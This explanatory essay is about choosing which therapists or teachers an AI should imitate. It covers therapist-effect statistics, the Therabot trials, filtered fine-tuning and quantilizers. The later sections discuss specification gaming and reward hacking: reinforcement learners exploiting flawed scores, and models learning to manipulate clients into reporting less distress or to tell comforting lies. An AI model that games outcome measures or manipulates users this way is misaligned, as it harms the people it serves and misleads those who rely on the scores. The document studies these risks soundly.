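Staying above average is much easier than staying at the top. With a therapist effect of 5% and 30 patients in each round, only about 40% of the therapists in the top tenth in the first round would be there again in the second, even if nobody's ability had changed. With a therapist effect of 1.5%, the figure would be about 22%. Turnover at the top is therefore expected even when therapists differ in skill, and a developer shouldn't drop a therapist after one ordinary year.

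By the same reasoning, a therapist who comes first every year is surprising. Psychotherapy Networker's *Supershrinks* (2007) describes a therapist called Dawn whose clients had the best results at her agency seven years running. Some people consulted for the article attributed results like hers to chance, but chance can't explain Dawn's if the story is accurate. Among ten equally good therapists, the same one would come first seven years in a row about once in a million tries. Being somewhat better than her colleagues isn't a good explanation either, because even the best therapist in an agency would usually miss first place in a year or two through bad luck. Either Dawn was far better than her colleagues, or some other advantage, such as the kind of client she attracted, lasted all seven years.

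Another check is whether a result depends on one person. Lutz and colleagues note that in Project MATCH, a large trial with 54 therapists, the significant differences between therapists came mainly from one of them. When that happens, avoiding the outlier helps more than searching for exceptional practitioners among the rest.

Good teachers also tend to stay good. In the random-assignment experiments by Kane and his colleagues, at least 70% of a rated difference between teachers reappeared among new students. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 47% in Brown and colleagues' study, because shrinkage had already been applied to the teachers' ratings but not to the therapists'. Teachers' performance drifts over the years, so a developer should match recordings with results from about the same time. A teacher's strong results from 2012 are better evidence about lessons filmed that year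 than about lessons filmed in 2020.

### A different outcome gives a different ranking

The therapist rankings so far have each used a single measure, usually a symptom score. Janse and colleagues also recorded whether clients dropped out, whether the therapist referred them elsewhere, how many sessions they had and how satisfied they were. Therapists accounted for 2.6% of the variation in symptom change, compared with 3.8% in satisfaction, 4.7% in dropout, 5.1% in referral and about 7% in the number of sessions.

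Doing well on one measure was a poor predictor of doing well on the others. The correlations between therapists' averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.32 in absolute value. The researchers then sorted 67 of the therapists into four groups, putting those with similar profiles together.

| Group | Therapists | Improvement in symptoms (SD) | Dropped out | Referred elsewhere | Satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
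| Good results, few dropouts | 15 | 0.90 | 7% | 10% | 8.3 |
| Good results, many dropouts | 26 | 0.91 | 22% | 10% | 8.3 |
| Weaker results, many referrals | 9 | 0.67 | 14% | 23% | 8.3 |
| Weaker results, less satisfied clients | 17 | 0.55 | 13% | 9% | 7.9 |

Neither symptom scores alone nor satisfaction ratings would separate the first two groups. A developer who chose by symptom scores would select 41 therapists, 26 of them from the group that lost more than a fifth of its clients. That group's symptom results probably look better than they should, because many of the clients who left have no final score.

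Noise partly explains why the correlations are weak. With missing scores excluded, therapists had about 50 symptom results each on average, and because therapists differ so little, the reliability is only about 0.5. A true correlation of 0.5 between symptom results and dropout would show up as roughly 0.3. The grouping method will also produce groups from almost any data, and Janse and colleagues acknowledge that 68 is a modest number of therapists to compare. The table is good evidence that developers should record dropout separately, but weaker evidence that there are four types of therapist.

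Kraus and colleagues measured 12 areas of clients' lives and problems and found that therapists' effectiveness was somewhat specific to the area. A developer building a system for depression should therefore rank therapists by how much their clients' depression improves, even if a general distress score is easier to obtain.

### Therapists who are better at one therapy

A therapist's rank can also depend on the treatment. *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) combined data from five trials in which the same therapists gave some depressed patients CBT and others psychodynamic therapy. In CBT, therapists work directly on thoughts and behaviour, while in psychodynamic therapy they mostly explore emotions and relationships. The 30 therapists had received similar training in both, and each averaged about 13 patients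 in CBT and 12 in psychodynamic therapy.

The two treatments worked about equally well overall, but not for every therapist. For 16 of the 30 therapists, the estimated difference between their CBT and psychodynamic results was below 0.20 standard deviations. For the other 14, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.65, and 11 of them did better with CBT. The largest difference, 0.65, is about three times the gap between an average therapist and one whose effectiveness is one standard deviation above average.

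With about a dozen patients per treatment, luck alone would often produce raw differences of 0.4. Coyne and colleagues allowed for this by using estimates after shrinkage, and found that therapists' differences still varied significantly more than chance would explain. This result calls for some caution because about 30% of patients had no final depression score. The trials also randomly assigned patients to treatments but not to therapists, so some therapists may have had easier patients in one treatment.

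A developer who wants a model to deliver CBT should therefore rank therapists on their CBT patients where possible. However, this reduces the sample and makes the ranking less reliable. If each therapist has 30 patients, half of them in CBT, reliability falls from 0.61 with all patients to 0.44 with CBT patients alone, assuming the therapist effect is still 5%. When therapists have few patients, it may be better to start from their overall results and adjust only if their results in the two treatments clearly differ.

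### Choosing sessions instead of people

Keeping transcripts of individual cases that went well, regardless of who the therapist was, is a poor way to select for skill, because the reliability formula gives only *r* for a single patient. Suppose the therapist effect is 5% and a developer keeps the most successful tenth of all cases. The patients in those cases did 1.75 standard deviations better than average, but their therapists are only 0.09 standard deviations better on average. Choosing the top tenth of therapists by their results with 30 patients each raises that figure to 0.31.

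That comparison leaves out one advantage of selecting cases. Therapists do better work on some cases than on others, and the formula counts this as luck. If a further 5% of the variation in outcomes came from how well the therapist handled that particular case, the gain would double, but only to 0.18.

Selecting individual sessions by their scores is even harder. Lutz and colleagues divided the variation in patients' scores into three parts, using questionnaires that patients filled in throughout treatment. About 8% came from differences between therapists, 40% from differences between patients of the same therapist, and 52% from changes between the same patient's sessions. So when a score stands out, on average only about 8% of the deviation reflects the therapist, and part of the rest reflects how the patient felt that day. A developer who kept the sessions followed by the best scores would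 mostly be selecting weeks when patients felt better.

Selecting single successes also favours replies with more variable results. Suppose one kind of reply improves clients by 0.2 standard deviations on average, with little variation (a standard deviation of 0.5). A more provocative reply has no effect on average, but its results vary widely (a standard deviation of 1.5). If a developer keeps only sessions followed by an improvement of more than 1.5, the provocative reply will be kept 34 times as often. Averaging over 30 clients is much safer, because a therapist who used the steady reply would have a better average than one who used the provocative reply about three times in four.

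Imitating successes can fail even when luck plays no part in choosing them. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that label recorded actions with the outcome that followed, then train a model to imitate the actions that led to a desired outcome. It proves that the trained model can do worse than the behaviour it learned from, and that repeating the process can make it worse each time. In a simple example with two tasks, the trained model earned about 13% less reward than the original behaviour.

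The trouble comes from mixing records of people who had different goals. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the method in effect first averages together everything people did in a given situation, whatever their goal, and then gives more weight to actions that tended to produce the desired outcome. The second step improves the model, but may not make up for the harm done by the first.

Imagine sessions in which an anxious client says he will skip a family gathering. In half of them, the therapist wants to reduce his avoidance, and asks a challenging question 90% of the time and comforts him 10% of the time. In the other half, the therapist wants to calm him that day, and comforts him 90% of the time and asks a challenging question 10% of the time. Suppose the client's avoidance falls after 60% of the sessions in which the therapist asks the question and 40% of those in which the therapist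 comforts him.

The developer pools all the sessions and keeps those after which avoidance fell. Questions and comfort are equally common in the pool, so the kept sessions contain them in a ratio of 60 to 40. A model that imitates those sessions asks the question 60% of the time and reduces avoidance in 52% of sessions. The therapists who were trying to reduce avoidance asked it 90% of the time and succeeded in 58%. The model does worse than these therapists even though it learned only from successful sessions. More transcripts wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

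In this example, the developer can solve the problem by separating the sessions by goal before selecting the successes. If the developer keeps only the successful sessions of therapists who were trying to reduce avoidance, 93% of the kept sessions contain the question, and the model does slightly better than those therapists. But therapists' goals rarely appear in transcripts, so the developer would need to ask the therapists or have clinicians judge the goal from the session.

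## Whether copying effective practitioners reproduces their results

Suppose a developer selects the top tenth of therapists, judged on 30 patients each, and they have the expected real advantage of 0.31 standard deviations over their colleagues. A model trained on their transcripts will have that advantage only if the transcripts contain what makes them effective, the model learns it, and it still works when a machine does it.

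Losses at these steps compound, so even moderate ones can remove most of the advantage gained by careful selection. To illustrate with invented figures, if 70% of the advantage shows in the transcripts, the model learns 70% of that, and 70% of what it learns works on people who know they are talking to a machine, then only about a third of the advantage remains, or 0.11 standard deviations. That would raise a 60% recovery rate to about 64%, compared with about 71% for the selected therapists.

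### What the record can miss

A transcript of the session with the client who plans to skip his sister's wedding includes the therapist's question, but not her tone or the few seconds she waited before asking it. The question may also have worked because seven earlier sessions had given the client reason to trust her. A developer can supply those sessions as context during training, but a new user of the model will not have had them. Other causes of success lie outside the sessions, such as the good relations that Ricks's "supershrink" had with patients' parents.

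An AI may not need to copy everything that separates good therapists from weak ones. Pereira and Barkham (2015), in *An Exceptional, Efficient, and Resilient Therapist*, cite earlier research in which resilience distinguished more effective therapists from less effective ones. If resilience helps because it keeps a therapist attentive to the last client of a bad day, a model doesn't need it. Sessions from weaker therapists' good days might then be nearly as useful for training as stronger therapists' ordinary sessions.

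Hansen, Lambert and Vlass published a case study of Vlass herself, a therapist they called Eri and had singled out for her clients' results. The study compared clients who improved suddenly with clients who suddenly got worse. In a commentary on it, Pereira and Barkham list five things that stand out in her work: she combines two theoretical approaches consistently, actively refers clients to other resources, takes a broad view that most clients can relate to, tailors her materials to each person, and adjusts treatment using the questionnaire her clients complete at every session.

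A developer could find most of these in a good set of records. It is much less clear that they explain Eri's results, because she worked the same way with the clients who got worse. Both they and the clients who improved were impressed by her "way of being". The clients who improved agreed more with her about the goals and tasks of therapy, and she described them as motivated and resilient. They had also started with higher distress scores, which tend to fall somewhat whatever the therapist does. In four of the five sudden improvements, the change came after the first session, so a developer who searched a long course of therapy for the decisive moment would often be searching the wrong sessions.

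Pereira and Barkham wanted to know more about Eri's experience as a therapist, what she did between sessions to improve, and her state of mind while she worked, none of which would appear in a transcript. Case studies like this one can suggest what to look for in the records of effective therapists, but a study of one therapist with no comparison can't show which of her habits matter.

### Teachers who learned from stronger colleagues

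An experiment in Tennessee gives better evidence that one practitioner can learn another's skill. In *Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work*, Papay, Taylor and colleagues paired weaker teachers with stronger ones in the same school and asked them to work together on their teaching for a year. The study covered 14 schools and 136 teachers of mathematics or reading.

The researchers chose the stronger partners by observed skill, without using students' test scores. Tennessee's principals and their deputies watch every teacher several times a year and give marks from 1 to 5 on 19 skills, such as questioning and managing behaviour. A teacher counted as weak if their average mark was 3 or lower and at least one skill was below 3. A computer program then identified colleagues who scored 4 or 5 in the skills the weak teacher lacked, and chose the set of pairs that matched the most weaknesses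 with strengths.

The program paired weak teachers with stronger ones in all 14 schools, but only seven schools, chosen at random, received the list of pairs. The researchers could therefore compare weak teachers in those seven schools with the weak teachers who had been paired in the other seven. Students of the weak teachers scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in the schools that received the list, which is well over half the gap between an average teacher and one a standard deviation better. About 61% of the weak teachers took part as the weaker partner, so the effect on those who did may have been nearer 0.20. The stronger partners' own students did no worse.

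With so few schools, luck is a serious alternative explanation. The random draw had 128 possible outcomes, and four of them would have produced a difference of at least 0.12. The estimate for the following year was larger, at 0.25, but far too imprecise to rely on, and about a third of the teachers had dropped out of the data by then.

For a developer, the most useful finding is that students gained more when the partner was strong in the weak teacher's problem areas. They gained 0.19 when the partner was strong in more than about half of those areas, and about 0.04, which could easily be chance, when the match was poorer. The weak teachers' marks also rose most in the skills where their partner was strong, although the principals giving those marks knew about the experiment. But Papay and colleagues found little sign that the partner's past record of raising test scores mattered. Many partners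 were unremarkable overall, and the program would accept one from around the 40th percentile of the school.

This suggests choosing demonstrators skill by skill, such as taking explanations from one teacher and classroom management from another. Student results may still help in choosing them, since the estimates for partners' past results were also imprecise. Papay and colleagues also describe a study by Jackson and Bruegmann in which teachers improved after a colleague with better student results joined their grade. A one-standard-deviation improvement in colleagues' value-added raised the scores of the teachers' own students by 0.03 to 0.04, and the gain lasted after the teachers stopped working together.

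Imitation learning is only loosely comparable to what the paired teachers did. They reported watching each other teach, but also discussing their evaluations and exchanging advice. A weak teacher could ask why her partner had let a pupil struggle with a problem, then try the same thing and get feedback. A model trained on recordings learns only from the lessons themselves, though it can learn from far more of them than any teacher could watch.

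IES's *Using Teacher Evaluation Data to Drive Instructional Improvement* (2015) describes a much larger randomized trial of the pairing programme, planned for about 1,400 schools over five years. A trial of that size could show whether the match in skills causes the gains.

### Practice and feedback for therapists

Psychotherapy's version of this idea is called *deliberate practice*. A therapist picks one small skill that needs work, rehearses it repeatedly outside sessions, and gets feedback, ideally from an expert coach. James and colleagues describe a second study by Goldberg's team, at a counselling centre in Calgary that introduced both outcome feedback and deliberate practice. Over seven years and 153 therapists, results improved by an average of 0.035 standard deviations over time, and new recruits did not explain the improvement. Therapists at the American university centre had slowly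 got worse. The Calgary centre introduced several changes together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice.

James and colleagues studied an English service whose recovery rates had been below the national standard of 50%. They followed it through three 18-month periods. In the first, the service ran as usual. In the second, managers replaced two hours of supervision a month with an hour every week, led by a dedicated team of supervisors who reviewed each patient's progress. In the third, therapists also met monthly in small groups to rehearse skills that they and their supervisors had chosen, and staff organised events to support their own wellbeing.

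The main analysis followed 35 therapists and counsellors who stayed throughout, and their 3,373 patients. The figures below show how much patients' depression scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 27.

| Period | Therapist effect | Lowest-ranked therapist | Highest-ranked therapist | Patients who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual service | 4.9% | 4.0 points | 8.2 points | 49.8% |
| Closer supervision | 4.7% | 4.0 points | 8.0 points | 54.7% |
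| Skills practice added | 1.8% | 6.0 points | 7.8 points | 56.0% |

Differences between therapists narrowed mainly because the weakest therapists' results improved. If that is right, weak therapists can learn at least part of what separates them from average ones, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to teach it to a model.

The evidence is weak, however. The service had no control group, and the uncertainty intervals for the three therapist effects overlap. The lowest-ranked therapist in the third period may not be the same person as in the first. Six of the 35 therapists were still in training during part of the first period and might have improved anyway. The table also exaggerates the narrowing, because its estimates are shrunk more when the estimated therapist effect is small. Undoing the shrinkage with the formula from the previous section gives a gap between top and bottom of roughly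 7 points in the first period and 4.5 in the third. Across everyone the service employed, the therapist effect rose from 4.4% to 6.6% and then fell to 3.4%.

The weaker therapists also didn't copy the best ones. James and colleagues note that the supervisors were senior but didn't necessarily have better patient outcomes than the people they supervised, and nobody checked how much the groups practised. The service may have improved through rehearsal, closer supervision or better morale. Of these, only rehearsal resembles training a model, but it depends on feedback about the learner's own attempts, which pure imitation learning doesn't provide.

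### Therabot and the trouble with real transcripts

Developers have tried training models on therapists' words for several years. *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers* (2021) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, on 306 transcripts of therapists helping people who cared for a relative with dementia. The researchers assessed basic qualities of the model's output, which does not show that it could help a caregiver.

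The best-documented attempt is Therabot, a chatbot that Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth College began developing in 2019. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that the first version learned from online peer support groups, where people with serious problems comforted one another. When told that a user felt depressed, this version replied that it wanted its own life to be over.

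In the podcast *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*, Jacobson says that for the second version, the team used thousands of videos that teach psychologists how therapy should go. Some showed real patients and others showed actors. The therapists were presumably good examples by the profession's own standards. Yet when a researcher typed that she was depressed and asked what to do, the model answered "Mm hmm, go on". By about the fifth message, it usually traced the user's problems to a parent.

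Imitation learning should be expected to produce the murmur from such data. Suppose therapists murmur "mm hmm" in 15% of their turns and never word any other reply the same way twice. "Mm hmm" is the most probable reply, even though therapists say something else 85% of the time, and a model that always gives its most probable reply will say little else. In person, the murmur comes with eye contact and the patient can tell that someone is listening, but on a screen it looks like indifference. Choosing therapists with better outcomes would not have solved this, because good listeners murmur too.

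The habit of blaming parents is harder to explain. A therapist in a training video may have had good reason to ask that patient about her mother, and the model learned to raise the subject without learning why the therapist did. A larger, more recent model would probably follow the reasons better and avoid both mistakes, but it could still copy subtler habits that are just as irrelevant to its own client.

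Jacobson's team then stopped using recordings and wrote its own examples. More than 100 people spent three years writing hypothetical situations and responses based on well-supported treatments. The final Therabot therefore learned from examples of what a therapist should say. The team judged these examples by whether they agreed with established methods, mostly cognitive behavioural therapy, and not by the results of the writers' own clients.

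*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested the chatbot Therabot on 210 adults recruited through online advertisements. All had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average reduction of 51% in depressive symptoms.

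That figure includes improvement that would have happened anyway. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, depression scores fell by 6.1 points among Therabot users and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. The chatbot's advantage was 3.5 points, a worthwhile gain but only 57% of the users' total improvement. The advantage was similar at eight weeks (3.7 points). Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, by around 0.8 standard deviations after four weeks.

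The trial shows that people can benefit from a model that learned from clinically approved dialogue, but not how much the dialogue contributed. John Torous, a psychiatrist who was not involved, told the newspaper that ordinary ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, might have had a similar effect. Jacobson replied that a waiting list is a reasonable comparison because most people with these conditions get no treatment, and that he hoped to compare Therabot with human therapists later. His answer makes sense for a health service deciding whether to offer the chatbot. But a developer choosing which therapists a model should imitate needs a trial that compares versions of the same underlying model trained on different sets of therapists.

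That comparison matters more now than when the trial ran. Jacobson told CrisisTalk that the tested versions used the open models Falcon and Llama 2, which are far weaker than current ones. A current model has already been trained on a lot of writing about therapy, so carefully written examples may improve it less.

### How people respond to a machine

Therabot's users formed a working relationship with the program, which some critics had expected would never happen. They exchanged an average of 260 messages with it and rated the relationship about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. Some gave it nicknames, and several told it they loved it. The team had trained it to respond to such statements as therapists do, by acknowledging them and turning the conversation back to the user's feelings.

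Even when the relationship is warm, each technique may not work as it would in person. People also use a chatbot in situations where no therapist would be present. Therabot's users wrote to it in the middle of the night when they couldn't sleep, and just before events that made them anxious. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that a patient whose homework is to face a feared situation could take the chatbot along. Recordings of weekly sessions contain few examples of what to say at such moments, however good the therapist. Written scenarios can cover these moments, but they show what clinicians think would help, with no record of whether it did.

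Staff monitoring the Therabot trial had to step in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, so the results are for a chatbot supervised by humans. By July 2026 Therabot was in beta testing, and Dartmouth reported that several more trials were finishing or about to start.

Other recent results are mixed. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored chatbot sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbots showed a lot of empathy but did not consistently adapt cognitive behavioural techniques to the individual. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports on a chatbot that failed to help with anxiety or depression around childbirth. That failure is a reason not to assume that Therabot's results apply to chatbots in general, but it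 counts against imitation only if the chatbot learned from practitioners.

### Sessions that took place in writing

Text-based counselling removes one obstacle to copying effective therapists, because the transcript contains nearly everything the therapist and patient exchanged. Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, studied about 15,000 patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy through typed messages. They trained a model to label what therapists wrote, then compared the labels with patients' results. Patients were more likely to improve when sessions contained more of the therapy's techniques for producing change, and less likely when more of the conversation was unrelated to therapy.

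Some of the association between using more techniques and better recovery probably arises because the patient's condition affects what the therapist says. A therapist can easily get through the planned exercises with a patient who is already recovering, while a patient in crisis may need to talk about something else. A developer therefore can't conclude from this association alone that a model should use as many techniques as possible.

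In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) ranked counsellors at a text-message crisis service by how often people said they felt better afterwards. Compared with the least successful counsellors, the most successful used fewer stock phrases, checked their understanding when a situation was unclear, and moved sooner from exploring the problem to working on solutions. Only a minority of texters said whether they felt better, so the ranking could partly reflect who chose to reply. The researchers also didn't test whether other counsellors did better after adopting these habits.

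If responsiveness distinguishes the best counsellors, it will be hard to imitate, because their individual sentences look ordinary out of context and a model has to learn when to use them. Dolan's account suggests that chatbots are weakest at this.

### Copying experts' decisions

One way around the problem is to record what experts decide as well as what they say. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, says it reduces each therapy session to the structure of the exchange, the technique in use and the "shape of the clinical move" before training a model. The company does this mainly for privacy, but the reduction should also remove many murmurs and personal mannerisms. It could also remove wording and timing that mattered. The developer still has to choose whose sessions to use, because distilling a mediocre session yields a mediocre clinical move.

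Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, asked experienced mathematics teachers to review real tutoring conversations in which a student had made a mistake. The teachers recorded the type of error, their strategy and their goal, then wrote a reply. Raters much preferred the replies a language model wrote with these decisions to those it wrote without them. Randomly chosen decisions made the replies much worse, so the benefit came from fitting the strategy to the student.

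Some of the same researchers built this approach into a tool for human tutors and tested it in a randomized trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 students (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024, *Tutor CoPilot*). During online lessons, tutors could ask the tool for suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. Among students of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

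These students showed measurably greater mastery, at least by the end of the lesson. The weakest tutors' students gained most, as the weakest teachers' students did in Tennessee. A human tutor still decided what to send, so the result may not hold for a model working alone. The experts were experienced teachers, and the trial did not test whether choosing experts based on their own students' results would have raised mastery further.

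## When choosing by outcome becomes optimizing for outcome

Choosing demonstrators by their clients' results rewards manipulation that improves those results, whereas plain imitation ignores what happened to the client. Suppose a few therapists get good scores by persuading clients to report less distress than they feel. A developer who ranks therapists by those scores will keep too many of the manipulative ones, and the model will learn to do what they do.

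Two lines of research suggest opposite conclusions about how serious this is, although the short proofs behind them are compatible. In the first, training on successes is a form of reinforcement learning, which would bring back the pressure to manipulate. In the second, selection is a weak form of optimization, with a strict limit on how common any bad habit can become.

### The proof that selection is optimization

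Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that training a model to imitate only successful records also raises a lower bound on the quantity that reinforcement learning maximizes. Their argument takes only a few lines and builds on older work in robotics and statistics.

Let *x* be the complete record of one client's therapy. D(*x*) is the probability that the practitioners produce that record, and p(*x*) is the probability that the model would. R(*x*) is 1 if the record passes the filter, for instance because the client recovered, and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning would maximize the model's success rate:

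J = Σ p(*x*) R(*x*)

The developer only has records from practitioners, so the next step is to multiply and divide by D(*x*):

J = Σ D(*x*) R(*x*) · p(*x*)/D(*x*)

For any positive number *w*, *w* ≥ 1 + log *w*, and the two sides are equal only when *w* = 1. Putting the ratio p(*x*)/D(*x*) in place of *w* gives

J ≥ Σ D(*x*) R(*x*) [1 + log p(*x*) − log D(*x*)]

Only log p(*x*) depends on the model, and R(*x*) removes every failed case from the sum. If *q* is the share of records that pass the filter, what remains is

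J ≥ *q* × (average of log p(*x*) over the kept records) + a constant

Imitation learning maximizes the average in brackets, apart from terms for the client's own replies, which the model's training can't change. (*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states the bound with the factor *q* written out.) Imitating the successful records more closely therefore raises a lower bound on the model's success rate. If "success" means a low score on a questionnaire, the bound rises whether the model gets those scores honestly or by manipulation.

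### How strong the optimization is

Raising a floor under the success rate does not necessarily maximize that rate. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. Pulling the left lever succeeds half the time, and pulling the right lever always succeeds. The demonstrators pull each equally often, so they succeed 75% of the time. Among their successes, right pulls outnumber left pulls two to one. A model trained on those successes therefore pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and succeeds 83% of the time. This improves on the demonstrators, but a reinforcement learner would always pull the right lever.

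The bound explains why the model stops there. The floor and the true success rate are both 0.75 for the demonstrators' behaviour. For the trained model, the floor is 0.79 and the true rate is 0.83. A model that always pulls the right lever has a true rate of 1, but its floor is minus infinity, because log p(*x*) is minus infinity for every kept record of a left pull. Filtered imitation therefore favours actions that worked more often, but keeps some probability on every action that worked at least once.

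Selection can still be powerful when scores are accurate. Qin and Springenberg report results for simulated robots learning movement from a varied set of recorded attempts. For a one-legged hopping robot, copying all the attempts scored 18, copying the best tenth scored 76, and the best reinforcement learning method scored 95. Across three robots, copying the best tenth closed between 45% and 75% of the gap between plain imitation and the best reinforcement learning method. Selecting among therapists will improve a model much less, because therapists account for only about 5% of the variation in their patients' outcomes, while a robot's score depends almost entirely on what the robot does.

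Some refinements of filtered imitation remove the limit. Qin and Springenberg propose giving kept examples more weight the more likely the model is to produce them, relative to the demonstrators. In the lever example, their method learns to always pull the right lever. On competition mathematics problems, it raised a model's score from 56.7% to 66.7% with the same thousand training examples. This is useful in mathematics, where a checker can verify the answers. In therapy, the same change would push the model further toward whatever raises the questionnaire score.

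Zhu and colleagues studied a similar method and found that it can concentrate on a shrinking part of the training data. Training on 10,000 medical questions lowered their model's score by 2.2 points. When they added a penalty for moving away from the original model, training raised the score by 10.7 points instead. A developer who uses such a method to get more out of a few good transcripts is no longer doing plain imitation.

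*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that even unfiltered imitation can be written as reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the expert exactly, so the link to reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to pursue outcomes. The danger depends on what is rewarded. A filter adds clients' outcomes to the reward, but only for clients the practitioners treated. J is the success rate the model would have if clients reacted to it exactly as they reacted to the practitioners, and nobody checks whether they do.

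### The proof that selection is limited

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to get some of the benefit of optimizing a flawed score while limiting the damage. Her *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. It imitates when *q* = 1, and as *q* shrinks toward 0, it comes to choose only the highest-scoring action anyone demonstrated.

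A developer who keeps the top tenth of therapists and trains a model to imitate them, weighting each equally, is building an approximate quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. Each "action" here is one practitioner's whole way of working.

The proof that this is limited takes one step. Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* among all demonstrators and Q(*a*) its probability after selection. The top fraction has a total probability of *q*, so dividing by *q* makes the probabilities of the kept actions add up to 1. An action above the cut-off therefore has Q(*a*) = D(*a*)/*q*, and an action below it has Q(*a*) = 0. An action that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its probability and falls in between. In every case,

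Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*

Picking from the top fraction *q* of actions makes no action more than 1/*q* times as common as it was in the original distribution. Average harm also rises to at most 1/*q* times its original level, as long as hidden benefits can't cancel out harms. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's summary of Taylor's work, picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the original distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

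Counting people gives the same result. If 20 of 1,000 therapists manipulate their clients and a developer keeps 100, at most 20 of those 100 can be manipulators. This limit holds no matter how inaccurate the score is or how much it depends on luck.

### If 2% of practitioners manipulate

The worst case is usually far from what happens. Suppose that 2% of practitioners manipulate, which raises their scores by one standard deviation, and that scores otherwise follow the same normal distribution for everyone. The cut-off for the top tenth is then about 1.31 standard deviations above the honest practitioners' average. About 9.4% of honest practitioners and 37.7% of manipulators score above it. Manipulators who pass are therefore 0.02 × 0.377, or about 0.75%, of all practitioners. Since 10% of all practitioners pass, manipulators are about 7.5% of the chosen group.

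Selection has almost quadrupled their share, but the share is still well below 20%, the most it could reach however much manipulation raised scores. If manipulation raised scores by two standard deviations, the share would be about 15%.

The 1/*q* limit holds only if the model samples its replies, because the calculation assumes that the model reproduces each behavior as often as the chosen group does. A model that always gives its most probable reply doesn't do that, as the "mm hmm" example showed. If 30% of the chosen therapists tell the same comforting lie in some situation and the rest each say something different, that model will tell the lie every time.

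### When a quantilizer is the best choice

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares quantilizers with pure imitation and full optimization. True performance is the sum of a measured score U and a part I that the score misses. I is negative where the score overstates a practitioner's performance and positive where the practitioner does good that the score doesn't record. The average of I over all the demonstrators is at least −*k*, so the score may be wrong about individuals but can't overstate the group's average performance by more than *k*.

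The best strategy in the worst case then depends on which way the score can be wrong. In the table, *c* is a limit on the error in one direction.

| How the score can be wrong about one action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates by any amount, understates by at most *c* | Quantilizer | Average score of the top *q*, minus *k*/*q*, minus *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
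| Understates by any amount, overstates by at most *c* | Full optimization or pure imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest possible score minus *c*, or demonstrators' average score minus *k* |
| Any amount in either direction | Pure imitation | Demonstrators' average score minus *k* |

The term *k*/*q* comes from the limit on how common selection can make an action. If hidden harm averages *k* across all demonstrators, selection can multiply it by at most 1/*q*. When the score can be wrong in both directions, pure imitation does best, because selection drops some practitioners, and they may be the ones doing the most good that the score misses. Some teachers, for example, keep students in school without raising their test scores.

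Therapy seems closest to the first row when the main worry is inflated scores. Suppose the score never understates benefit, so *c* = 0, and a developer keeps the top tenth of therapists, judged on 30 patients each. With a therapist effect of 5%, their new patients should score about 0.31 standard deviations better than average. Selection then has a better guarantee than imitating everyone if 9*k* is less than 0.31, which means *k* is below about 0.034. If all the hidden harm comes from the 2% who manipulate, selection would still have the better guarantee even if each of them left patients as much as 1.7 standard deviations worse off than their scores suggest.

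If the score also misses benefits, a *c* of just 0.034 would eliminate that margin, even with no hidden harm. The guarantee is so fragile because it assumes the worst case, in which the chosen therapists do all the hidden harm and the rejected ones do as much hidden good as possible. A developer with some evidence about how the score goes wrong can reasonably accept more selection than the theorem would support.

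Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score:

| Task | Demonstrations | What the score rewarded | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley | 901 | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Making a one-legged robot hop | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Playing video pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

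Reinforcement learning exploited the flaw every time. The car sat on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks.

Quantilization did not consistently beat plain imitation, although the paper's abstract says that it beat the baselines. In the hopping task, copying the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than copying all of them, but milder selection barely helped. In the car and pinball tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where the theory guaranteed anything, because the hidden part of the score could only be a penalty.

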